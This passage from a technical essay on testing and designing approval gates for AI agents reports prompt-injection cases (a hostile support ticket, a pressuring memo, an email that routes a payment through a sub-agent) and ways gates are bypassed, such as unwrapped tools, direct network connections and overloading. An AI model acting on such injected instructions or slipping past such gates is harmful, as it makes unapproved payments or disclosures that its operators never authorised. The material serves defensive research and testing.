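Whether a tool can be cancelled depends on how it runs. Python can interrupt some functions but can't safely stop one in a separate thread, which continues after the caller is told the run is over. The OpenAI Agents SDK avoids part of this problem by not allowing timeouts on tools it can't interrupt.

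Khan argues that the controls' names and documentation lead operators to expect more than the frameworks deliver, but doesn't claim that all of these behaviours are bugs. The argument is strongest for the approval pause, because Khan found no documentation warning that parallel actions continue.

### How often models trigger the problem

Khan next connected live models to LangGraph, in a workflow with the approval request on one branch and the sensitive action on another. The test used three tasks that had tended to cause the problem, with 300 runs for each of four models. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the sensitive action took effect during the pause:

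| Model | Runs with an action during the pause |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| deepseek-chat | 0 of 300 |

These rates measure how often a model asked for the sensitive action together with other tool calls. Whenever it did, the action ran during the pause because it was outside the workflow's paused branch. If the approval had come directly before the action, the action would have waited, as it did in the random workflows.

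Khan found little exposure on ordinary tasks. GPT-4o and Claude worked through customer-service cases from τ-bench, a benchmark by other researchers, and made tool calls in 431 turns. They asked for a sensitive action in 71 of those turns, but never together with a harmless lookup. They tended to collect information first and then make changes one at a time. GPT-4o asked for two or more changes at once in 9 of its 52 turns with sensitive actions, and Claude never did so.

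This habit offers limited protection. When Khan wrote five tasks that each needed two independent changes, such as deploying software and notifying a team, GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. An attacker can also encourage the dangerous combination. When a support ticket contained a hostile instruction, GPT-4o requested a refund together with lookups in 95 of 100 runs, compared with 7 for Claude and none for Gemini. GPT-4o is an old model, so its rates may not apply to current ones, but the framework tests didn't depend on any model.

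Khan also found 13 public reports of related failures from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex. The reports describe repeated actions, runs that continued after cancellation and confusion between parallel approval requests. None describes a sensitive action that took effect while a person was still deciding whether to approve it, although an operator might not notice if this happened.

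The office agent has some protection because `submit` is outside the framework and requests approval for each payment separately. A tester can check this by proposing two payments of €2,600 in the same step and rejecting both. The fake bank should receive nothing. The tester can then approve a payment, make the framework repeat the step, and confirm that `submit` refuses the second proposal because the invoice is already paid.

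An `http_post` has no such protection. If the framework repeats the step, `submit` treats the new proposal as a new request and issues another permit. The comparison program finds two effects and two permits, so it reports nothing wrong. To detect the repetition, the test has to compare the number of web requests with the number the task needed.

### SoundGate

Khan's own gate, SoundGate, solves this by giving each action a key that stays the same when a framework retries it. SoundGate is a separate program, and a short wrapper around each tool asks it for permission before the tool acts. It applies four rules:

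1. It holds an action that needs approval until someone decides.
2. It refuses a rejected action permanently, even if the framework submits it again.
3. It releases each action only once in a run.
4. After someone cancels a run, it refuses all further actions from that run.

A hold stops only the held action, so other branches can keep reading files or looking things up. The developer has to choose the keys carefully. If the wrapper creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate can't detect a repeated attempt. If two different actions share a key, SoundGate refuses the second one.

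SoundGate prevented every violation that Khan had found in the six frameworks and still released approved actions. In 1,200 live runs with actions routed through SoundGate, no action occurred during the pause. In another 20 τ-bench runs with automatic approval, it released all 20 changes the agent asked for. It typically took 1.1 ms per change, and a typical run lasted more than half a minute.

Khan also used model checking, in which a program checks every state that a simplified version of a system can reach. For up to four runs with three keys each, the checker examined about 75 million states without finding a violation. A machine-checked proof extended the result to any number of runs and keys. Both results apply to a mathematical model of SoundGate's decisions. To test whether the real program matched the model, Khan ran 12 million random operations on both and found no difference.

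Random tests showed that SoundGate could release a held action when the framework resubmitted it without requesting approval, and that a later decision could then release it a second time. Model checking showed that a late rejection could mark an action as rejected after SoundGate had already released it. Khan fixed both errors and added tests for them.

All of SoundGate's guarantees depend on complete mediation, meaning that every privileged action must go through the gate. A tool without the wrapper can act without approval, and SoundGate's linter catches only some of these omissions. Khan therefore tested two ways to have the Linux kernel control a tool's network access. One puts the tool in a private network with no outside connection. The other uses small programs attached to the kernel to block every connection except those to the gate. A forgotten wrapper then causes a visible connection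 error instead of an unapproved action.

The five Python frameworks passed their SoundGate tests inside such a private network, and the kernel refused connections from a tool without the wrapper. Neither method covers files, local connections between programs or shared memory, so Khan added a filter on system calls. The filter blocked all three channels for a test tool that could otherwise use them.

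SoundGate gives permission, but the tool itself has to perform the action, and a tool that can reach only SoundGate can't contact a bank. This didn't matter in Khan's tests in the private network, which needed no outside services. A real deployment would need something like the office agent's executor, outside the restricted process, to carry out approved actions.

### Injecting faults

A gate can pass every test while all its parts work and still fail dangerously when one of them breaks. Fault injection means breaking a part deliberately. For the office agent, useful tests include:

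- **Stop the supplier register.** `submit` should refuse the payment.
- **Fill the disk that holds the log.** The executor should not pay without a record of the attempt.
- **Leave an approval request unanswered.** The payment should never go out.
- **Stop the executor after it marks a permit as used but before the bank answers.** After a restart, the agent should not be able to pay the same invoice until someone has asked the bank what happened.
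- **Restore an older copy of the permit records.** A permit that the executor has already used should not work again.

After each test, the tester has to check the fake bank's record as well as the response from `submit`, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing happened. In Khan's timeout test with CrewAI, the caller received an error only after the late action had taken effect.

Khan ran similar tests on SoundGate. When SoundGate wasn't running, the wrapper refused the action. When Khan killed SoundGate during a session, the next action failed too. After a restart, SoundGate accepted new work but still refused to repeat an action it had released before the crash. If its log has a damaged entry anywhere except at the end, SoundGate refuses to start until someone repairs the log, since it might otherwise lose the record of a cancellation or an earlier release.

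Another test sent SoundGate about 180,000 malformed messages, including random data, forged approvals and incomplete requests. None led to a release. A crashed gate wouldn't release anything either, so Khan also sent valid requests between groups of malformed ones and confirmed that SoundGate still answered them.

### Comparing two independent gates

A tester can also send the same requests to two separate implementations of the gate. If their decisions differ, at least one implementation has a mistake or the policy is ambiguous.

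Liu used this approach in a benchmark for systems that work like the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The figures come from the revision dated 6 November 2026. The benchmark tests eight rules, which Liu calls execution invariants:

1. A tool's description can't give anyone authority.
2. Approval can't replace a missing permission.
3. The gate works out which resource a request refers to and doesn't rely on the caller's claim.
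4. A permission works only for the person or program it belongs to.
5. A permission covers a particular action and resource, and stops working when it expires or someone withdraws it.
6. In a controlled transfer, labelled data goes only to a destination that accepts that kind of data.
7. The log explains each refusal with a record of that particular attempt.
8. A request carries the protocol information it needs, and an approval works once, for the request it belongs to.

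Liu's system, HCP, keeps permissions, tasks and records in one program. For comparison, Liu built a second system that splits the checks between a gateway and a service and uses none of HCP's policy code. Both received the same permissions, data labels and requests.

| System | Attacks that succeeded | Legitimate workflows completed |
|---|---|---|
| No checks on execution | 18 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
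| Connection controls, with approvals accepted | 11 of 18 | 24 of 25 |
| Connection controls, with approvals declined | 3 of 18, and 1 inconclusive | 14 of 25 |
| HCP | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |
| Independent gateway | 0 of 18 | 25 of 25 |

HCP and the independent gateway made the same decisions, so the protection seems to come from the eight checks rather than from keeping everything in one program. A company could add those checks to an existing gateway. The connection controls did much worse even though they included identity checks and approval prompts. Declining every approval stopped more attacks but also stopped almost half of the legitimate work.

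Liu designed both gates and the rules they enforce, so comparing the gates can't reveal a rule that Liu forgot or misunderstood. A separate test with real MCP servers shows this limit. Both gates stopped an agent from writing to a forbidden file, but they let it read a secret and copy it into a permitted file, because their ordinary permission checks don't follow data from one call to the next.

Liu prevented the copy by giving the agent a handle, a reference it could pass to another tool but couldn't read. The gate could then check the label on the data before the transfer. This worked in both systems, but it didn't help if the agent already knew the secret or if the secret had the wrong label.

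### Removing one check at a time

When all the tests pass, the gate may be working well, or the tests may be too weak to find its faults. Testers can tell the difference by making a copy of the program, removing one check and running the tests again. At least one test should now fail. For the office agent:

| Removed check | Test that should fail |
|---|---|
| `execute` no longer checks whether a permit is used | The test that sends the same permit twice and expects one payment |
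| `execute` no longer compares digests | The test that changes the account number after approval |
| `execute` no longer evaluates the policy again | The test that blocks a supplier after approval |
| `submit` continues after an error | The test that stops the supplier register |
| The sandbox permits outside connections | The test that tries to reach the bank from a skill |

If the suite still passes with one of these checks missing, it needs another test. Such gaps occur in real systems. For example, Jing discovered reusable approvals that design review had missed.

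Liu removed 16 checks from HCP in this way and ran all 43 benchmark cases each time. Removing the check for a matching permission let six more attacks succeed. But seven of the removals let no additional attacks succeed, including those that disabled the approval requirement and approval expiry.

Those seven checks still mattered. For some, another check stopped the same attack. For others, no case in the main benchmark included the relevant attack. Liu wrote narrower tests that detected when six of the seven were missing. The seventh was the audit log, which records actions but doesn't affect whether they happen. Someone relying only on the main benchmark might have removed these checks as unnecessary.

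Khan made five changes to SoundGate's rules. A test of every possible sequence of operations on a small example caught four of them. The fifth caused an error only if an approval and a cancellation arrived at almost the same time, so tests that performed one operation at a time could not find it. A tool that tries the possible orders of events in parallel threads found it. Some tests of the office agent should therefore send approvals, cancellations and repeated proposals at the same time.

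### What passing tests cannot establish

Passing tests are evidence only about the routes, settings and software versions tested. A framework update can change how the program handles a pause, and a new skill can start another script. Khan tested particular releases, so some entries in the framework table may already be out of date. A company should repeat the tests after every update, including updates to libraries that seem unrelated to payments.

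Making many attempts doesn't remove this limit. SoundGate prevented every early action in 300 runs with GPT-4o, but statistically the true failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%. That figure applies only to runs like those Khan tested.

The recorder can have gaps too. If a sink such as a domain name lookup is missing from both the recorder and the call graph's list, the static analysis and the tests will both miss any route to it.

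Fokou, Khan and Liu each designed the system they tested and most of the attacks against it. Someone else might have thought of other attacks. Publishing the tests, as Fokou did, makes it easier for others to add their own.

None of the three sets of tests proves complete mediation. Khan treats it as a condition that a deployment must meet, and Liu makes no claim about routes outside the entrances that the benchmark controls. Developers can reduce the remaining uncertainty by limiting the number of possible routes. If the sandbox gives skills only one connection, to `submit`, testers don't have to anticipate everything a skill might do. They can concentrate on that connection, the sandbox's settings and the privileged programs behind the gate, including scripts such as `publish.sh`.

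## What does a gate cost, and what can it not prevent?

Even if nothing can bypass `submit`, the office agent can still do harm, because the policy may allow a harmful action. Tests for bypasses can't detect this, since the action goes through `submit` with a valid permit. A stricter policy prevents some of the harm, but it takes time, blocks some legitimate work and needs maintenance.

### Permitted actions that do harm

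Bakker sends a correct invoice for €1,240, and the warehouse then finds the goods are broken. Bakker is in the supplier register, the invoice is unpaid and the amount is below the limit, so `submit` pays it. An employee who had heard about the broken goods would have waited, but the policy has no rule about broken goods. Azure SRE Agent made a similar mistake when it used valid access to shut down a virtual machine.

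Several harmless actions can also do harm together. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asks a coding agent to copy a settings file from another project and later to publish the new project on GitHub. Either request is reasonable alone, but the settings file contains a private key, and publishing the project exposes it. Adam and colleagues saw this happen with Claude 4.5 Haiku. The office agent could similarly expose a customer list by writing it to a working folder and later copying that folder to the website.

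### Private data and permitted destinations

The company might also let the agent send delivery details to a courier's website. If a message claims that the courier needs the recipient's date of birth for insurance, the agent might copy it from a staff profile into the form's notes field. The agent is allowed to read the profile and contact the courier, but nobody has agreed to this disclosure.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested how readily models do this. The researchers asked five DeepSeek and Claude configurations to prepare a product offer and supplied an invented customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation. A memo claimed that the offer needed these details. Each configuration ran once on every combination of six levels of pressure in the memo and four levels of privacy instruction.

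Across all sessions, including those without an explicit restriction, the share with a disclosure ranged from 20.8% to 75.0%, depending on the configuration. Of the 90 sessions with an explicit restriction, 40 still contained a disclosure. Under the strongest instruction, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed no data, but the three Claude configurations did so in 8 of 18 sessions. Dong and colleagues captured the proposed calls without sending them, so the figures measure what would reach a gate, not how much data deployed agents leak. They propose a monitor that checks each field against the purpose and destination of the call.

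### The confused deputy

A trainee who has no right to order payments can still ask the office agent to pay Bakker. `submit` takes the trainee's identity from the login, but its policy checks only the supplier, the invoice and the amount, so the payment goes through on the agent's authority. To block it, the policy would also have to check whether the person making the request may order payments.

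*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines this confused-deputy failure as a case where the agent has access that the user lacks. In its example, an employee who isn't allowed to see the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer.

The name comes from *The Confused Deputy*, in which Hardy describes a compiler on a commercial computer service. Users could run the compiler and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. When one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, that permission allowed the compiler to overwrite the billing records.

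The compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the company, and couldn't indicate which one it was using. Hardy's solution was to use a capability for each output file. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and a user without a capability for the billing file couldn't name it as a target.

Surapani and colleagues describe how the problem can arise when agents share work. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message includes a request to make a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the user's task was read-only. The payment service accepts the sub-agent's request because it comes with a valid credential, which identifies the caller but doesn't show that a stranger's email started the chain.

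Requiring both the agent and the employee to have permission to make payments would stop the trainee. In the inbox example, this check would still allow the payment if the employee is allowed to make payments, even though they asked only for a summary. The permission therefore has to be specific to the task, and it must not grow when one agent gives work to another.

Three papers from 2026 develop this idea:

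- *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require a cryptographic record that traces the authority at every step back to a person's grant.
- *DelegateGuard* (2026) proposes capabilities for a stated purpose. They would limit which outputs a delegated agent can reach and whether it can widen its authority, pass it on or keep it after the user withdraws it.
- *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a withdrawal must interrupt agents already at work, which a check at the start of the task can't do.

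Developers often have to add even basic checks themselves. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All of them let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call, such as an account number, are authorised before the tool runs.

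Mellafe Zuvic's gate, ScopeGate, compares those values with lists set by the operator. It refused all 29 unauthorised calls that an attacking model produced over 40 attempts, even though the model received the reason for each refusal. This check protects against a changed account number, but an account on the list can still receive an improper payment.

### What a monitor can enforce

Better rules can prevent some of these harms, but a gate can enforce only some kinds of rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before a forbidden one. Such a monitor has a record of past steps and can inspect the next one, but it has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done with different data.

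Schneider showed that it can enforce a policy only if the policy meets three conditions. In the notation below, *p*(*s*) means that the run *s* complies with the policy:

1. Each run complies or fails by itself. A set of runs satisfies the policy exactly when *p*(*s*) is true for every run *s* in the set.
2. Later steps can't repair a failure. If *p*(*t*) is false for a finite run *t*, it is also false for every run that begins with *t*.
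3. A failure shows up after a finite number of steps. If *p*(*s*) is false, then *p* is already false for some finite opening part of *s*.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. "No payment above €2,000 without approval" is one. Rules that depend on earlier actions can be safety properties too. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. To enforce it, the monitor only has to record whether a read has occurred.

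The result excludes several things that a company might want from a gate:

- **Exact control of information flow.** Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the message would have been if the secret were different, and a single run can't settle that. A monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as no messages after reading the secret, but this also blocks harmless messages.
- **A guarantee that something will happen.** `submit` can prevent an improper payment to Bakker, but it can't guarantee that Bakker gets paid, because the planner may never propose the payment.
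- **A guarantee that nobody waits forever.** However long someone has waited, the system might still respond later, so no finite run proves a failure.

A monitor also can't enforce every safety property. For example, it can't enforce a rule that nobody may wait more than ten seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, therefore distinguishes between actions that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe. The office agent's gate can refuse a payment, for instance, but it can't stop a supplier from sending an email.

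Schneider's limit doesn't apply to compilers and proof tools because they can examine all possible runs of a program in advance. This is one reason to combine a gate with the static methods.

Despite this limit, a gate can prevent some of the office agent's failures. "Never pay for goods that the warehouse has rejected" and "never pay at the request of someone without payment rights" are both safety properties. To enforce them, the gate needs the rules and reliable access to the relevant facts.

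### Rules about history and origin

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a gate called FORGE that can use the whole history of an agent's run. Its policies are in Datalog, a language of logical rules originally developed for databases. In simplified form, the office agent could have these rules:

```text
Private(e) :- ReadsStaffFile(e).
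Private(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Private(f).

Outside(e) :- ReadsOutsideText(e).
Outside(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Outside(f).

Deny(a)    :- HttpPost(a), Private(a), Outside(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The last rule blocks an `http_post` that depends on both a staff file and text from outside the company. The two rules containing `DependsOn` carry the labels through any number of intermediate steps, so the last rule still applies if the data is first copied to another file.

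FORGE handles each action as follows:

1. It records messages, tool calls and results in a graph, with links from each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it.
2. When the agent proposes an action, FORGE pauses it and waits until the graph contains everything the action may depend on.
3. It adds the action's details and the user's authenticated identity.
4. It applies the rules. A denial overrides any permission, and a default applies if no rule settles the matter.
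5. It releases the action, or blocks it and gives the agent a reason.

In one demonstration, a coding agent wrote a search function that was open to attack through the database, then tried to publish the code. FORGE blocked the attempt because no security scan had covered the latest edit. The agent ran a scan, which the code failed, then corrected the code, which passed a second scan. This kind of rule can prevent harmful sequences of actions that are each permitted on their own.

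In another demonstration, a manager's agent asked a personal agent when its owner was free, and the first reply mentioned doctor's appointments and family events. FORGE blocked that reply, and the second gave only times. A language model judged whether the text revealed why the owner was busy, so this check can miss a carefully worded disclosure, as Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge.

They also tested two policies on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent. The stricter policy refuses any consequential action after untrusted text has entered the context. The more flexible one checks where an action's arguments came from and whether the user asked for its effect. All four configurations repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, a simple defence built into the benchmark:

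| Additional defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| List of tools chosen by a model from the user's request | 73.4% | 3.1% |
| FORGE, checking the origin of arguments | 62.5% | 0.9% |
| FORGE, strict information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |

Checking the origin of arguments gave almost the same security as the strict policy and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. But the completion rate was still 21 percentage points lower than with the repeated request alone. The tool list prevented most of the attacks and lowered the completion rate by about half as much, though it can't stop an attacker from changing the arguments of a tool on the list. FORGE's rates in the table include some attacks in which the agent attempted harmful calls but FORGE blocked them all. Without those, the rates fall to 0.2% for the more flexible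 policy and 0.3% for the strict one. The attacks that still succeeded involved the agent's final written answer, which FORGE didn't check in this test.

FORGE's guarantee holds only if every relevant action passes through FORGE and its graph is accurate. For example, FORGE intercepts calls to two common network libraries, but not code that opens a connection directly.

### Policies for a particular task

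A fixed policy can't anticipate every purpose a tool might serve. Adam and colleagues let the user or application set a new policy for each call. One of their example policies permits file changes only in the current project and forbids sending data over the network while the agent is working with sensitive code.

Static analysis lists what a tool can do, such as writing files or contacting other computers. The tool's developer puts a small sandbox around each operation, and the analysis confirms that every operation has one. The client sends the sandbox a policy with each call. For the project with the private key, this policy can hide the settings file while the agent publishes everything else.

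Adam and colleagues compared their prototype with a general sandbox and with static analysis alone in three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Only the prototype allowed all three harmless versions and blocked all three harmful ones. This shows the benefit of per-call policies, but the test assumed that a correct policy was already available for every call, so it left out the hardest part, working out what the user would permit.

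### Delay and refused work

The gate's own decision usually takes little time. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median delay, measured from the agent's side, was 0.72 ms, and SoundGate's typical delay was about 1 ms. Refusals can take much longer because the model has to read the explanation and try something else. On AgentDojo, the average run took 5.93 seconds with the repeated request alone, 7.70 seconds with FORGE's more flexible policy and 10.18 seconds with the strict one.

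Refusals can also improve an agent's work. In a customer-service test with three models, FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's airline score fell slightly. The company's rules were part of the tasks, so the agent learned from a refusal that it was about to make a mistake.

People are less willing to accept a gate that blocks necessary work. Jing's design with a sandbox refused 11.1% of ordinary tasks. ScopeGate refused none of ten harmless calls, but ten calls are too few to establish a low error rate. A gate that refuses one harmless call in five would still allow all ten about 10% of the time.

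A late refusal can also leave a task half finished, as when `submit` refuses an order after the agent has paid the deposit. Adam and colleagues suggest treating the actions for one request as a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. *Kairos* can hold some effects until that is decided, but an ordinary bank transfer is difficult to undo. Chinaei points out that refusals can also reveal information to an agent, such as the existence of a protected item.

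### Writing policies and answering requests

Rules are hard to maintain because they affect one another. At Hardy's company, each new permission created security problems in programs that had been safe, and each new restriction broke legitimate programs. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

One of the several dozen rules in FORGE's airline policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change to a booking. But it accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even for another booking, so a "yes" to one change could authorise a different one. The rule is short and looks reasonable, and the gate would enforce it as written.

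Researchers disagree about whether a language model should help write policies. Palumbo and colleagues let a model translate written rules into Datalog, then check that each requirement has a rule and each rule has a source. Adam and colleagues suggest that a model could create a policy for each task. Mellafe Zuvic rejects any policy content from a model, even if prepared in advance, because an attacker who can influence the model could also influence the rules.

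The risk of letting a model write a gate's rules depends on what the model reads and who checks the result. An outsider has little opportunity to interfere if the model drafts rules from the company's own handbook for an employee to review. But if the model writes a rule during a task, after reading a stranger's email, the stranger could change what the gate permits.

When a policy doesn't settle whether to allow a request, the gate refers it to a person. If `submit` sends a manager 30 genuine payment requests each working day and one fraudulent request a year, the manager approves about 7,500 genuine requests for each fraudulent one that arrives. At that rate, people can easily stop reading the requests. Adam and colleagues add that someone may not understand what a request will do, especially if it shows only a shell command.

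A company can reduce the number of approval requests by letting the gate decide routine cases, but then more harm gets through without human review. The €2,000 limit is one such compromise. It's best to ask for approval only when the person has information the gate lacks, such as whether the goods arrived intact.

### When the gate fails or someone takes it over

A gate that fails closed blocks every privileged action when it stops working. If `submit` is down on the last day of the month, the company can't pay any suppliers through the agent. An attacker who can't obtain a payment may therefore try to overload the gate. Employees may also create an emergency route around it, which can remain in use after the gate is working again.

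The gate is also an attractive target. In the simplest version of the office agent, one process applies the policy, holds the bank credential and writes the log. An attacker who takes over that process can make payments and record false approvals for them. Someone who can edit the policy can get payments approved without breaking into the process.

Moving all authority to one component reduces the number of dangerous components but makes the remaining one more dangerous. This is still an improvement if the component is small, has few administrators and gets careful review. It may not be an improvement if the company keeps adding tools, plug-ins and credentials to it.

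### One gate or several

The main argument for one gate is that reviewers have one policy to inspect, one log to search and one place to make a change. The argument is stronger when rules depend on earlier actions. If one gate controls file access and another controls the network, neither can enforce "no `http_post` after reading a staff file" unless it receives the other's records.

The argument for several gates is that they don't all fail together and each can use local knowledge. For example, a bank can enforce account limits better than an agent framework can. Schneider points out that letting separate components enforce their own policies reduces communication and makes each policy depend only on its own component.

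How gates are arranged matters more than how many there are. If each gate controls a different channel, a weak gate leaves its channel exposed, however good the others are. An action that has to pass two gates in sequence must satisfy both policies. Chinaei uses several checks in sequence so that a mistake in one does not necessarily let an attack through.

Two checks that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%, but only if their errors were independent. If both rely on the same supplier register, a false entry causes both to make the same mistake. Requiring work to pass both checks also increases wrongful refusals. If each refuses 5% of legitimate work, independently of the other, together they refuse almost 10%.

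A company can run several copies of one gate, so that another can take over if one crashes, and still have a single policy. FORGE's policy engine uses a group of workers, each with its own copy of the event graph, and a worker waits until its copy is current before deciding. The office agent's copies of `submit` would likewise need a current record of used permits, or two of them might each accept the same permit. Replication doesn't help against a bad rule or a programming error, because every copy has it.

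Mellafe Zuvic notes that the same decision code can run inside the application, in a local proxy or at a central gateway. A company can therefore enforce one policy in several places, as long as every privileged action passes through one of them and no model can alter the policy.

The layered design for the office agent already keeps the bank credential in a separate broker. The company could add several copies of `submit`, a shared record of permits, a policy that takes two people to change, and a daily limit at the bank that the gate's administrators can't raise. An attacker who took over every copy of `submit` could still approve false payments, but only up to the daily limit.
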